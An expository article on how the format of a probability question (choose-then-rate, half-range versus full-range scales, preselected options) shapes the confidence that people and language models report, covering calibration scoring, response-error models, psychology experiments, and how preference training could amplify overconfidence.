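# How the Framing of a Probability Question Affects the Confidence That Language Models Report and Training Rewards

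## How a probability is asked for, scored and trained

Stated confidence is the probability that a person or a language model reports for a claim, or for an answer just given. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) traces the practice in meteorology to 1906, when the government astronomer of Western Australia urged forecasters to attach a probability to every prediction. Psychologists later asked people to do the same for their answers to quiz questions. Language models, which are programs that learn to predict text and can then answer questions, are now asked too. If the reported probabilities are good, someone can act on the confident answers and pass the doubtful ones to an expert, as *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes.

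The reported number depends on more than belief. People and models may give different probabilities for the same question if the questioner asks for a choice first, starts the scale at a different point or reorders the options. Some of these differences may be artifacts of the format. They may also matter for training, because developers train models on judgments about which of two responses is better, and those judgments could favor the response that sounds more confident.

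### One question, four formats

Which is farther south, Rome or New York? (New York, by a little over one degree of latitude.) A questioner who wants a probability as well as an answer can ask in at least four ways:

1. Choose a city, then give the probability that the choice is right, on a scale from 50% to 100%.
2. Choose a city, then give the probability that the choice is right, on a scale from 0% to 100%.
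3. Without choosing, give the probability that Rome is the one farther south, on a scale from 0% to 100%.
4. Give one probability to Rome and one to New York, so that the two sum to 100%.

Formats 1 and 2 are choice-then-confidence formats. Format 1 uses the half-range scale, and the other three use the full-range scale. The example item in *Probability Judgment Accuracy* (Yates, Zhu and colleagues, 1989) uses format 1. Respondents check London or New York as the city farther north, then circle one of six values from 50% to 100%. In *Elicitations of Confidence*, Campbell (2024) calls choosing and then rating a "two-stage" elicitation and allows ratings below 50%, as in format 2. Campbell's "one-stage" elicitation is format 4.

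Suppose someone is 70% confident that New York is farther south than Rome. In the first two formats, they should choose New York and report 70%. In the third, they should report 30% for Rome, and in the fourth, 30% for Rome and 70% for New York. An analyst can convert each of these answers into any other, so a coherent respondent who makes no errors gives the same information four times. If the answers still differ after conversion, either the format has affected how the person reports the belief, or choosing a city has changed the belief itself, for instance by leading the person to look for reasons to favor that city.

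Lichtenstein and colleagues call format 3, with its preselected option, the "full-range method" and format 1 the "half-range method." These older names can mislead, because the two methods differ not only in where the scale starts but also in whether the respondent chooses an option. Only format 2 separates these two differences, since it keeps the choice and restores the lower half of the scale.

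Someone who picks the most likely of k options cannot coherently give it a probability below 1/k, which is 50% for two options and 25% for four. This minimum, called the chance floor, equals the accuracy of blind guessing and produces some errors by itself. An open question, such as "What is absinthe?", has no chance floor because it has no list of options, so any probability from 0% to 100% can be reasonable to report.

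### Scoring ten answers

A single probability can rarely be proved wrong. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy over many answers, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Overconfidence is the amount by which average confidence exceeds the share of right answers.

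Take ten answers to two-option questions, in format 1. The respondent gave 50% to five of them and 100% to the other five.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Squared errors, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 10 points too low | 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 |
| 100% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 20 points too high | 4 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1.00 |

Average confidence is 75% and the share right is 70%, so overconfidence is 5 points. That figure is small partly because the two gaps have opposite signs and cancel. Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents this by taking each gap without its sign. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, sort answers into ten bins of equal width and compute

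ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|.

Here ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. The result depends on the bins, and with all ten answers in one bin, the gaps cancel again and ECE drops to 0.05. It also depends on the formula. Tian and colleagues describe the measure with squared gaps, which would give 0.025 for the same answers. The idea is older than the name ECE, since Lichtenstein and colleagues list a "mean absolute discrepancy score" from 1961 that works in much the same way.

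The Brier score does not use bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. The ten answers in the table have a Brier score of (1.25 + 1.00) ÷ 10 = 0.225. This is slightly better than the 0.25 scored by what Yates and colleagues call a "uniform judge", who picks at random and always reports 50%.

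A second respondent gives the same ten answers but reports 70% for each. Seven are right, so overconfidence and ECE are both zero. The Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, better than the 0.225 of the respondent in the table. But because the reports are all the same, they are useless for deciding which answers to trust. The respondent in the table did separate a weaker group of answers from a stronger one, but gave the two groups the wrong probabilities. Reporting 60% and 80% instead of 50% and 100% would have reduced ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.20.

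A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy devised in the 1970s makes the trade-off exact. For a chosen answer the Brier score equals three terms:

Brier = c(1 − c) + calibration term − resolution term,

where c is the overall share right. The calibration term is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within groups. The resolution term is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and c. For the table the sum is 0.21 + 0.025 − 0.01 = 0.225. The constant 70% removes the calibration term and forfeits the resolution term. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, notes that the best a constant forecaster can do is to report the overall frequency, and that even this takes some knowledge, since a banker can guess the usual rate of loan defaults far better than a layperson can. A low ECE may therefore mean no more than that a respondent knows its own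 average accuracy. The Brier score is harder to satisfy in this way, and it is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that an honest report of one's probability gets the best expected score.

Researchers must also decide which probabilities to score. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues score the model's confidence in all four options of each question, including the three wrong ones, which should get low confidence. Others score only the confidence in the chosen answer. The two methods give different values for the same model, so it is safest to compare the direction of effects across papers rather than their size.

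### Four readings of a model's confidence

We can get a probability from a person only by asking, but there are other ways to get one from a language model. The model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token that could come next.

The token probability of an answer is the probability the model assigns to outputting it, rather than a confidence the model states. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues present a question with options A to D, end the prompt at the word "Answer:" and read the probabilities of the four letters. Many commercial models do not expose these values, so Tian and colleagues estimated them by sampling ten answers to each question and taking the share of the most common one. For free-text answers, they needed another model to decide whether differently worded answers meant the same thing.

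To measure P(True), the experimenter gives the model the original question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability the model assigns to "true". This resembles format 3, in which the model judges one preselected option, except that the proposed answer is often one the model produced itself.

The remaining two readings are stated confidence in the strict sense. To get a number, Tian and colleagues ask the model for its best guess and "the probability that it is correct (0.0 to 1.0)". This is a choice-then-confidence format on the full-range scale. In one version the model gives the guess and the number in a single reply, in another it gives the number in a second round of dialogue, and in others it lists two or four guesses with a probability for each. They call a single reply "one-stage", but each guess still comes before its number, so Campbell's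 use of the term is different.

For a verbal category, the model picks a phrase from a list and the experimenter converts it to a number. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues space seven phrases evenly from "very low" at 0 to "very high" at 1. Tian and colleagues based their numbers either on a survey of how 123 people interpret such phrases or on the measured accuracy of the answers to which the model attached each phrase. If a model uses "very high" for answers that are right 90% of the time, it will appear overconfident by ten points under even spacing, solely because of the conversion.

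These readings can disagree. A stated "90%" is itself a string of tokens, and it need not match the probability the model assigned to the answer before it. A change in one reading is therefore only weak evidence of a change in another, which matters most when the change comes from training.

### From base model to assistant

A base model is trained only to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually starting with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to give each token in those responses a higher probability. If the responses state answers without expressing uncertainty, the model learns to do the same, so instruction tuning could change the confidence it states before anyone compares two responses.

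Preference training uses comparisons. Its raw material is the preference pair: one prompt x, a response a that a human or a model judged better, and a response b that lost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, which assigns a score r to any response. The standard fit assumes that the probability of a beating b is σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. The pairwise loss that training minimizes is

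loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the winner leads by 2, and 2.13 when the winner trails by 2. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so correctness affects the loss only to the extent that the judges took it into account.

Two replies might both name New York, with one adding "I am 95% sure" and the other "I am 60% sure". If judges pick the surer reply in 60 of 100 comparisons, the loss is lowest when that reply's score is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

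Developers then train the assistant to increase these scores, commonly with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes responses that scored above expectation more probable and the others less probable. PPO also limits how much each update can gain from changing these probabilities. A penalty of strength β keeps the model near its starting point. If training reached the exact optimum, the new probability of each response would be proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the response's score.

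That exponent can turn a mild preference into a strong one. With β at 0.1, a lead of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the more confident reply by about 58, so two replies that began equally likely end at 98% and 2%. With β at 1, they end at 60% and 40%. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict how large the effect will be.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the assistant on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss has the same form as the reward model's, but with β × log(new probability ÷ old probability) in place of the score. If the preferred answers in the pairs tend to be more confident, DPO trains the assistant directly toward that confidence.

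Token probabilities can also become overconfident in a different way. Tian and colleagues observe that the objective favors concentrating probability on the most preferred answer over matching how often each answer is right. If a base model puts 70% on "New York" and 30% on "Rome", and "New York" scores higher by the same 0.41, training with β at 0.1 raises the probability of "New York" to about 99%. If the favored answer is right 70% of the time over many such questions, the model is severely overconfident, even if no judge preferred a confident tone.

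### The suspected chain

The suspicion that connects question formats to training has three links:

1. The format distorts the report.
2. The trainer, whether a human judge or a reward model, prefers the distorted report.
3. Training moves the model toward it.

An experiment can show that a format distorts reported probabilities only if it changes the format and keeps the questions and respondents the same. A gap between two formats then shows that at least one of them misreports the respondents' beliefs or alters them. Identifying which format does this also requires the correct answers and a check that random error in turning beliefs into numbers could not have produced the gap alone.

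Testing whether a judge prefers the distorted report requires pairs of responses that give the same answer and differ only in stated confidence. Otherwise, because confident answers may be right more often, a judge who rewards accuracy could appear to reward confidence. The pairs should include wrong answers, where high confidence is unwarranted. They should also include the specific inflation in confidence that a format produces. A general preference for confident prose would be a reason to expect overconfident assistants, but it would not show that the format contributes to the overconfidence.

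The cleanest way to test how training affects stated confidence is to train several copies of one model, changing only the reward or the preference pairs, and then measure their confidence and accuracy on new questions. Accuracy is needed because a model whose confidence and accuracy rise by the same amount has not become more overconfident. Comparing a base model with its finished assistant is much easier but much less informative, because instruction tuning, preference training and often the prompt format all differ between the two.

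## Errors that a format produces by arithmetic alone

Someone with perfectly calibrated beliefs can still look overconfident if they make random errors in turning those beliefs into numbers and, with the scale or scoring method used, upward and downward errors don't cancel out. These effects matter for the first link of the suspected chain, because a gap between formats is evidence of changed beliefs only if it exceeds them.

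### Errors at the ends of the scale

Suppose a respondent has no idea whether Rome or New York is farther south, picks one, and then states their confidence on a scale from 50% to 100%. The correct report is 50%, the lowest number on the scale, so any error must be upward. For a respondent who is certain and right, the correct report is 100%, so any error must be downward. Over many questions, the first respondent will look overconfident and the second underconfident, even though both judge their own knowledge accurately.

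The same limits apply to whole tests. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, point out that on the half-range scale, a group's overconfidence score can't be negative if it gets half or fewer of the answers right, and can't be positive if it gets them all right.

To estimate how large the effect is, they use a response-error model:

report = belief + error.

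The error is normally distributed with a mean of zero. If the judgment plus the error falls below 50%, the respondent reports 50%, and if it exceeds 100%, they report 100%. The general idea goes back to *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994), which treated probability judgments as true judgments disturbed by random error. In Merkle's *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, the respondent first chooses the option they believe more likely and the error enters afterwards, so it can change the number but not the answer.

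Juslin and colleagues fitted the model to almost 40,000 answers from their own laboratory, adjusting only the variance of the error. The best fit was a variance of 0.02, or a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. They then kept that variance fixed and changed the difficulty of the questions. The model predicted overconfidence of +0.06 when 50% of the answers were correct, falling in a straight line to −0.06 when 100% were correct and crossing zero near 75%.

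The first of these figures is easy to check. For a pure guesser, half the errors are negative, and the scale turns them all into reports of 50%. The positive errors average about 11 points. The mean report is therefore 50% plus half of 11 points, or between 55% and 56%.

### Why hard questions look overconfident

Psychologists call this pattern of greater overconfidence on hard questions than on easy ones the hard-easy effect, and many took it as a clue to how people reason. The ends of the scale are enough to produce some of it. Luck in the draw of questions can produce more, even when the reports contain no error. Juslin and colleagues give the example of four groups whose confidence and underlying accuracy are both 75%. By chance, two groups get 80% right and two get 70%. The lucky groups look underconfident by 5 points and the unlucky ones overconfident by 5, because the same luck affects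 both how hard the test appears and the overconfidence score.

Merkle puts this in general form. Let d be the share right on a test and f the average confidence, so that overconfidence is f − d. Across tests,

covariance(d, f − d) = covariance(d, f) − variance(d).

The result is negative (the hard-easy effect) whenever average confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. Under the response-error model, with questions for every test drawn from the same pool, this happens if the error variance is below the average of t(1 − t), where t is the belief. That average is 0.167 for beliefs spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and published estimates of the error variance range from 0.015 to 0.03. Perfectly calibrated respondents therefore show the effect, but so do respondents who ignore the questions and type numbers at random, so it can't be used to distinguish good judges from bad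 ones.

The effect of luck in the draw shrinks as tests get longer. At 75% accuracy, it typically moves the score by about 8 points on a 30-question test, but by less than half a point on a 10,000-question test. Errors at the ends of the scale don't shrink with length, so they matter more for language models, which researchers can test on thousands of questions.

The way an analyst groups the answers can also make unbiased reports look biased. Suppose respondents are 60% confident in half of their answers and 80% confident in the other half, and are right that often. Each report is 10 points too high or too low, equally often, so they report 50% or 70% for the first half and 70% or 90% for the second. Of the answers reported at 90%, only 80% are right, which looks like overconfidence. Of those reported at 50%, 60% are right, which looks like underconfidence. An analyst who could group the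 answers by the respondents' actual confidence would find no bias in either half.

Erev and colleagues reanalyzed three studies and found overconfidence or underconfidence in the same data depending on the method of analysis. In *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* (1996), Brenner, Koehler and colleagues correctly replied that the oldest measure, mean confidence minus overall accuracy, does not depend on the grouping. In the example above, this measure is zero because both averages are 70%. But selection and the ends of the scale both shift the mean itself.

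### Picking the higher of two estimates

The response-error model adds error after the respondent has chosen an option. If the error comes earlier, the respondent may choose an option because of it. Suppose two options are equally likely to be right, and the respondent's estimates are off by 10 points, too high for one option and too low for the other. The respondent picks the option at 60%, reports 60%, and is right half the time. Neither estimate is biased, since each option gets 60% on half of the occasions and 40% on the other half. The respondent is overconfident by 10 points because only the higher estimate is reported.

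If the two estimates need not sum to 100% and their errors are independent, both errors can go in the same direction. Under these conditions, the higher estimate averages 55%, which is still 5 points too high.

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that picking the option with the higher estimate is still the best policy, and that the mistake is to take that estimate at face value.

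The effect depends on how close the options are. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, revised the numbers in their earlier simulation but confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move apart. Likewise, selection inflates confidence only when the error in the probability estimates is large enough to change the choice. If one option is 70% likely and the estimates are off by 10 points, the respondent always picks that option, reports 60% or 80%, and is right 70% of the time.

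Overconfidence grows with the number of options when a model reports its highest estimate. Suppose four options are equally likely and each estimate is independently off by 10 points, with errors up or down equally likely. The highest estimate is then 35% unless all four errors are negative, which happens 1 time in 16. The model reports almost 34% on average for answers that are right 25% of the time, so it is overconfident by nearly 9 points, compared with 5 for two options.

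Whether selection occurs therefore depends on where the error arises. In *Brunswikian and Thurstonian Origins of Bias in Probability Assessment*, Juslin, Olsson and Björkman (1997) distinguish sampling error, which comes from learning about the world from a limited number of cases, from response error, which comes from putting a belief into numbers. Sampling error is present before the choice and can influence it. Response error arises after the choice, so it can't cause selection unless the format omits the choice.

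### One belief in three formats

When respondents give probabilities without choosing an option, the analyst has to infer their choice from the numbers. Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007), in *Option fixation*, follow the usual rule of counting the option with the higher probability as the choice and breaking ties at random. Under this rule, a response error can change the answer the analyst records.

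Suppose respondents believe an option is 60% likely, and such options are right 60% of the time. Half of their reports are 20 points too high and half are 20 points too low, so they report either 80% or 40%.

| Format | Confidence scored | Mean confidence | Share right | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose, then 0–100% | 80% or 40% | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 0.20 | 0.28 |
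| Choose, then 50–100% | 80% or 50% | 65% | 60% | 5 points | 0.15 | 0.265 |
| Preselected option, 0–100% | 80%, or 60% for the other option | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 0.20 | 0.28 |

In the first format, the two errors cancel. In the second, the scale has no 40%, so a respondent who would have reported 40% reports 50%, and the average rises. In the third, the analyst reads 40% for the preselected option as a choice of the other option with 60% confidence, but that option is right only 40% of the time. The recoding raises mean confidence by 10 points and lowers accuracy by 10.

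The ECE and the Brier score are the same in the first and third rows because recoding "40% for this" as "60% for that" reverses both the number and the outcome, which leaves the distance between them unchanged. Before recoding, the reports for the preselected option also average 60%, which is how often it is right. All 20 points of overconfidence in the third row therefore come from the scoring. This also matters for the second link of the chain, because a judge comparing responses would see "40%" and could not prefer a 60% that appears only in the analyst's recoded data. The judge would see the 50% in the second row, since it is in the response itself.

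Juslin, Olsson and Björkman predicted that, under the response-error model, full-range assessment would show more overconfidence than half-range assessment. By full-range they mean that respondents judge a preselected option, and the example is consistent with their prediction, with 20 points of overconfidence in that format and 5 on the half range. But respondents who choose an answer first and then use the full range show 0 points, which is less than on the half range. The predicted excess therefore comes from the missing choice, since the wider scale alone reduces overconfidence.

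An error of exactly 20 points is convenient but unrealistic. The next table gives the overconfidence, in percentage points, that results from normally distributed error with a variance of 0.02, the value Juslin and colleagues estimated.

| Belief in the likelier option | Choose, then 0–100% | Choose, then 50–100% | Preselected option, 0–100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0 | +5.6 | +11.3 |
| 60% | 0.0 | +2.0 | +8.8 |
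| 75% | −0.2 | 0.0 | +2.1 |
| 90% | −2.0 | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| 100% | −5.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Average, if beliefs are spread evenly | −1.0 | 0.0 | +3.0 |

These averages resemble what researchers have found in people. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) reproduces a chart with overconfidence close to zero for the half-range format and "marginal" overconfidence for the preselected option on the full range. The similarity is only weak support for response error as the cause, since many other explanations would also make overconfidence slightly higher in the full-range format. The rows of the table allow a stricter test. If response error is responsible, the difference between the formats should be large on questions where people are nearly guessing and vanish where they are nearly sure.

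Juslin and colleagues warn that scale-end effects on the full range are "perfectly confounded" with overconfidence. Response error flattens the calibration curve, which plots the share of correct answers against stated confidence. On the half-range scale, the curve pivots around 75%, so low reports look underconfident and high reports look overconfident. For a preselected option on the full range, it pivots around 50%, so statements given 90% are true less than 90% of the time and statements given 10% are true more than 10% of the time. Both deviations count as overconfidence, and a real bias toward extreme judgments would produce the same pattern.

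### Scoring all four options

When researchers score a model's confidence in all four options, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues do, exactly one option in four is right, however much the model knows. A model that gives every option 25% therefore has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.75 × 0.0625 + 0.25 × 0.5625 = 0.1875. If the model judges each option separately, the four numbers need not sum to 100%. It could give every option 100%, and its ECE would then be 0.75.

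The two ways of scoring can rank the same models differently. The table below assumes a model whose favored answer is right 70% of the time.

| Confidence reported | ECE, all options | Brier, all options | ECE, chosen option | Brier, chosen option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% for every option | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.45 | 0.4125 |
| 100% for every option | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 100% for the chosen option, 0% for the rest | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
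| 70% for the chosen option, 10% for each of the rest | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.21 |

The model in the third row is overconfident. It is certain of every answer and wrong about 30% of them. Scoring all options halves its ECE because the average then includes the smaller gaps for the three rejected options. With ten options and the same accuracy, the ECE would be only 0.06. Scoring all options heavily penalizes the model in the second row, which agrees with whatever option it sees. An ECE far above what certainty about one answer could produce therefore suggests that a model agrees with several incompatible options.

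If the four numbers sum to 100%, signed overconfidence is meaningless here, because mean confidence and the share right are both always 25%, whether the model is cautious or reckless. For the same reason, scoring every option removes the inflation that selection adds to the mean, but the ECE still reflects the errors. In the earlier example with four equally likely options and independent errors of 10 points, each report is either 35% or 15%, mean confidence is a correct 25%, and the ECE is 0.10.

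### Assumptions behind the error models

The response-error model fits the data of Juslin and colleagues closely, with a correlation of almost 1 between predicted and observed values, but this fit does not show that people's underlying beliefs are unbiased. Merkle notes that the estimated error variance is surprisingly large and probably includes systematic biases as well as noise. Treating all of it as error therefore assumes that the underlying beliefs are unbiased. The same equation can also reproduce data from models in which people give too little weight to the option they rejected.

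Another problem, raised by Sieck and colleagues, is that the error models offer little basis for predicting when the amount of error should change between formats. If analysts can choose a new variance for each format, they can explain many observed differences after the fact. The prediction in the second table of formats is testable only because it uses one variance for all three columns. A researcher could estimate that variance separately, for instance by asking the same people the same questions twice, and then hold it fixed.

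The predicted difference between the half-range scale and the preselected option also depends on the rule for impossible numbers. In the three-format example, a respondent on the half-range scale whose 60% belief comes out as 40% is supposed to write 50%. They might instead conclude that they had picked the wrong option and switch. Mean confidence would then be 70% and accuracy 50%, the same as for the preselected option, and the difference would disappear.

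Some overconfidence also looks too large for the ends of the scale to explain. Brenner and colleagues cite an experiment by Griffin and Tversky in which people judged which of two randomly drawn US states had the larger population. Mean confidence was 75% and accuracy 68%, an excess of 7 points. At that accuracy, the line that Juslin and colleagues derived from scale-end effects predicts an excess of only 1.5 points. Brenner and colleagues' own participants predicted how students with a given personality profile had answered a questionnaire. Their confidence averaged 72.1% and their accuracy 59.6%, an excess of 12.5 points where the line predicts about 3.4. Errors that arise before the choice add a selection effect that the line leaves out, so the remainder is not necessarily a bias in reasoning. But random error has to be large to account for a difference of 9 points.

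Some of this arithmetic applies to language models without further evidence. A scale that starts at 50% rules out lower reports from any respondent, and recoding changes a model's apparent accuracy just as it changes a person's. But a variance estimated from Swedish laboratory participants is weak evidence of the size of a model's response error, because a model may return the same number every time it gets the same prompt. Such a model's errors would appear as differences between its answers to equivalent wordings of a question or to similar questions, and they need not average to zero. A model with position bias, for instance, would favor the same position in the list each time.

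## Experiments on people: choosing first, and the range of the scale

In most of the experiments, people were less confident in an answer when they chose it before reporting their confidence. Psychologists had reason to expect the opposite. According to theories of attitude change such as cognitive dissonance, someone who freely picks one course of action then finds it more attractive, and the rejected one less so. If this held for quiz questions, asking people to choose first would create some of the overconfidence that researchers were using this format to measure.

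### Choosing an answer or judging a circled one

*Components of probability judgment accuracy* (Ronis and Yates, 1987) compared three formats. According to the summary in *The Effects of Choice and Ego-Involvement on Confidence Judgments* (Chow, 1999), 128 students answered 51 questions about general knowledge and upcoming professional basketball games. Some chose an answer and gave its probability on a scale from 50% to 100%. Others did the same on a scale from 0% to 100%. The rest saw one option already circled, were told that a coin toss had decided which, and gave the probability, from 0% to 100%, that the circled option was right. The experimenters inferred these students' choices from their probabilities by the usual rule.

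Overconfidence was 9.8 points among students who chose and then used the full range, and 16.5 points among those who judged a circled option. Students who chose and then used the half range fell in between. The order was the same for quiz questions and basketball games. The highest and lowest groups used the same scale, so the 6.7-point difference between them must come from choosing, from the circle, or from the way the analysts infer a choice, and not from where the scale starts.

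Sniezek, Paese and Switzer (1990), in *The effect of choosing on confidence in choice*, also predicted that choosing would inflate confidence, because people would feel committed to their answer and look for evidence to support it. They tested 104 students, again on general knowledge. One group chose answers, a second judged options that the experimenters had circled in an alternating sequence, and a third didn't answer the questions but estimated their chance of getting each one right. By Chow's account, the choosers were the least overconfident and also got the most answers right, while the students who saw circled options were the most overconfident. Some students were asked for the probability of being right and others for the probability of being wrong. The wording made no difference, although the experimenters had expected the question about being wrong to bring contrary evidence to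 mind.

Chow repeated the comparison with 100 students and 45 questions. Overconfidence averaged 8 points among students who chose their own answers and 13.5 among those who judged circled options. Chow told half of each group that research links performance on the test to "General Success in Life", expecting that choosing would inflate confidence once people cared about the result. Instead, choosers were less overconfident than the others by 9 points in this half and by 2 points in the other. That difference is hard to interpret because the two halves later rated their involvement almost identically, at 5.36 and 5.33 out of 7. The choosers also used the half-range scale while the others used the full range, a flaw that Ronis and Yates avoided.

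Chow describes an experiment by Scherer and De La Castro (1998) in which choosing did inflate confidence. They asked some participants to justify their ratings to the others. People who chose an answer were more confident, more overconfident and less well calibrated than people who judged circled options. Chow suspected that having to justify their ratings made people care more about their choices, but Chow's own attempt to make people care produced the opposite result, and the conflict remains unexplained.

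Koehler and Harvey (1997), whom Chow cites, found that people were less confident in their own answers than observers were in those answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report the reverse for language models.

### Attention to the circled option, or response error

Ronis and Yates, like Sniezek and colleagues, attributed the unexpected result to attention. They suggested that a circle leads people to search their memory for evidence that the circled option is right and to give little thought to the other one, whereas choosing requires people to consider both. Ronis and Yates had some direct evidence for this, since students who saw a circled option gave it a higher probability than the choosers did. They also said that some students may have doubted the coin-toss story and taken the circle as a hint.

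But favoring the circled option does little to raise overconfidence. Suppose a student is 70% confident that New York is farther south than Rome, and a circle around either city adds 10 points to its probability. With the circle around New York, the student reports 80%. With the circle around Rome, the student reports 40% for Rome, which the analyst recodes as 60% for New York, so the average is still 70%. The two effects cancel unless the student is so close to 50% that the circle changes the answer, or so close to 100% that the scale has no room for the increase.

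If beliefs are calibrated and spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a pull of 10 points toward the circled option adds only 1.5 points of overconfidence. The pull would have to be about 21 points to produce the 6.7-point gap in Ronis and Yates's experiment, and students would then side with the circled option on about 71% of the questions. Chow's students sided with it on 49%, but Chow found a gap of 5.5 points.

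Attention to the circled option could also make people's reports too extreme in both directions, without making them tend to agree with the circle. People who think only about that option may recall something in its favor and report too high a probability, or recall nothing and report one that is too low. Chow's 49% does not count against this explanation, but two other findings do. Sniezek and colleagues asked some students to rate their chances without answering, and these students were more overconfident than the choosers, even though nothing on their page was circled. Scherer and De La Castro found that choosers took no longer than people who judged circled options, although weighing both options carefully should take more time.

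Response error alone would produce the same order, even with no difference in how people think. The predictions below assume that beliefs are spread evenly between 50% and 100% and that response error is as large as Juslin and colleagues estimated.

| Format | Overconfidence found by Ronis and Yates | Overconfidence from response error alone |
|---|---|---|
| Choose, then 0–100% | 9.8 points | −1.0 |
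| Choose, then 50–100% | between 9.8 and 16.5 | 0.0 |
| Circled option, 0–100% | 16.5 points | +3.0 |

The predicted gap between the top and bottom rows is 4 points, and it would be almost 9 points if every belief were at 60%. Response error would therefore produce a gap of about 6.7 points on fairly hard questions. It should also lower the recorded accuracy of people who judge circled options. Their accuracy was lower in all three experiments that found the reversal, though the difference of about 2.5 points in Chow's could be due to chance.

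Response error is therefore the better explanation for most of the gap between the formats. But the group that rated its chances without answering needed no recoding, so its extra overconfidence must have another source. Response error also does not explain why students tended to agree with the circled options in one experiment, although that tendency adds little to the gap.

There is little evidence that choosing first inflates people's confidence. But response error explains only the differences between the rows of the table, not the overall level of overconfidence. It predicts that people who choose first and use the full range will be slightly underconfident, whereas these students were overconfident by almost 10 points.

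### Neglecting the rejected option

That remaining overconfidence may arise partly because people look mainly for reasons to support their answer, whatever the format. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested this in *Reasons for Confidence*. Their participants first answered ten two-option questions in the usual way, choosing an answer and then giving a probability from 50% to 100% that it was correct. For ten more questions, they had to list every reason they could find for and against each option and rate each reason's strength before choosing.

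Among the 68 people whose answers the researchers could use, overconfidence fell from 9.1 points to 2.8, because average confidence dropped by 2.3 points and accuracy rose by 4. The participants had no feedback on their performance that they could use to adjust their numbers. Koriat and colleagues concluded that the bias lies at least partly in how people weigh evidence, and not only in how they translate a feeling of confidence into a probability. Over the ten questions, the average participant listed 18.3 reasons for an option and 13.4 reasons against one.

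A second experiment, with 200 people, tested which reasons mattered. Participants chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons of a specified kind, and then gave a probability. Each group also answered a set of questions without writing reasons.

| Reasons written after choosing | Overconfidence without reasons | Overconfidence with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One for the chosen answer | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |
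| One against the chosen answer | 7.4 points | 5.2 points |
| One of each | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |

Writing a supporting reason changed almost nothing, as one would expect if people already think of such reasons unprompted. Writing an opposing reason helped, but less than summaries of this experiment tend to imply. The calibration term of the Brier score improved significantly, from 0.015 to 0.009, but the 2.2-point drop in overconfidence could easily be due to chance. Writing one reason of each kind produced no significant improvement. Writing one reason for each option before choosing didn't help a further 44 participants either. Opposing reasons were also hard to produce. The researchers excluded 11 of the 66 people asked for them because they wrote only or mostly supporting reasons, though the improvement in calibration stayed significant when those 11 were included.

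Later researchers have had trouble repeating the result. Sieck and colleagues cite two failed or difficult attempts, from 1982 and 1992. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), lawyers predicted whether they would achieve their goals in a case, and those who first listed reasons they might fail were no better calibrated. Predicting the outcome of one's own work differs from answering a quiz question, but if listing contrary reasons dependably reduced overconfidence, it should have helped the lawyers too.

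Sieck and colleagues therefore tried a different way of getting people to consider the rejected option. They proposed that people quickly sense which option is more familiar, search their memory for an explanation of why it is true, and base their confidence on how good the explanation seems. They call this "option fixation". People give the other option little thought, even though they could often construct a fairly good explanation for it too.

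To counter this, they had respondents choose an answer, then showed them the question again with only one option. Respondents imagined they had never seen the other option and gave a probability from 0% to 100% that the option shown was true. Then they did the same for the other option. In two experiments, these separate judgments produced lower confidence and less overconfidence than the standard procedure.

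This is better evidence of a real bias than overconfidence alone, because only the way of judging the questions changed. However, the standard procedure, as Sieck and colleagues describe it, uses a scale from 50% to 100%, while the separate judgments use one from 0% to 100%. With the response error assumed above, the wider scale alone would lower reports by about 1 point on average and by 5 to 6 points for pure guesses.

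The same theory offers an explanation for why choosing first reduces overconfidence. In this account, people who are asked for a probability after making a choice treat it as a second request for information, so they look for information they have not yet used, including evidence about the option they rejected. Sieck and colleagues therefore predicted that choosing first would matter less when people judge the options separately, since they would already have considered both.

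### From single statements to pairs

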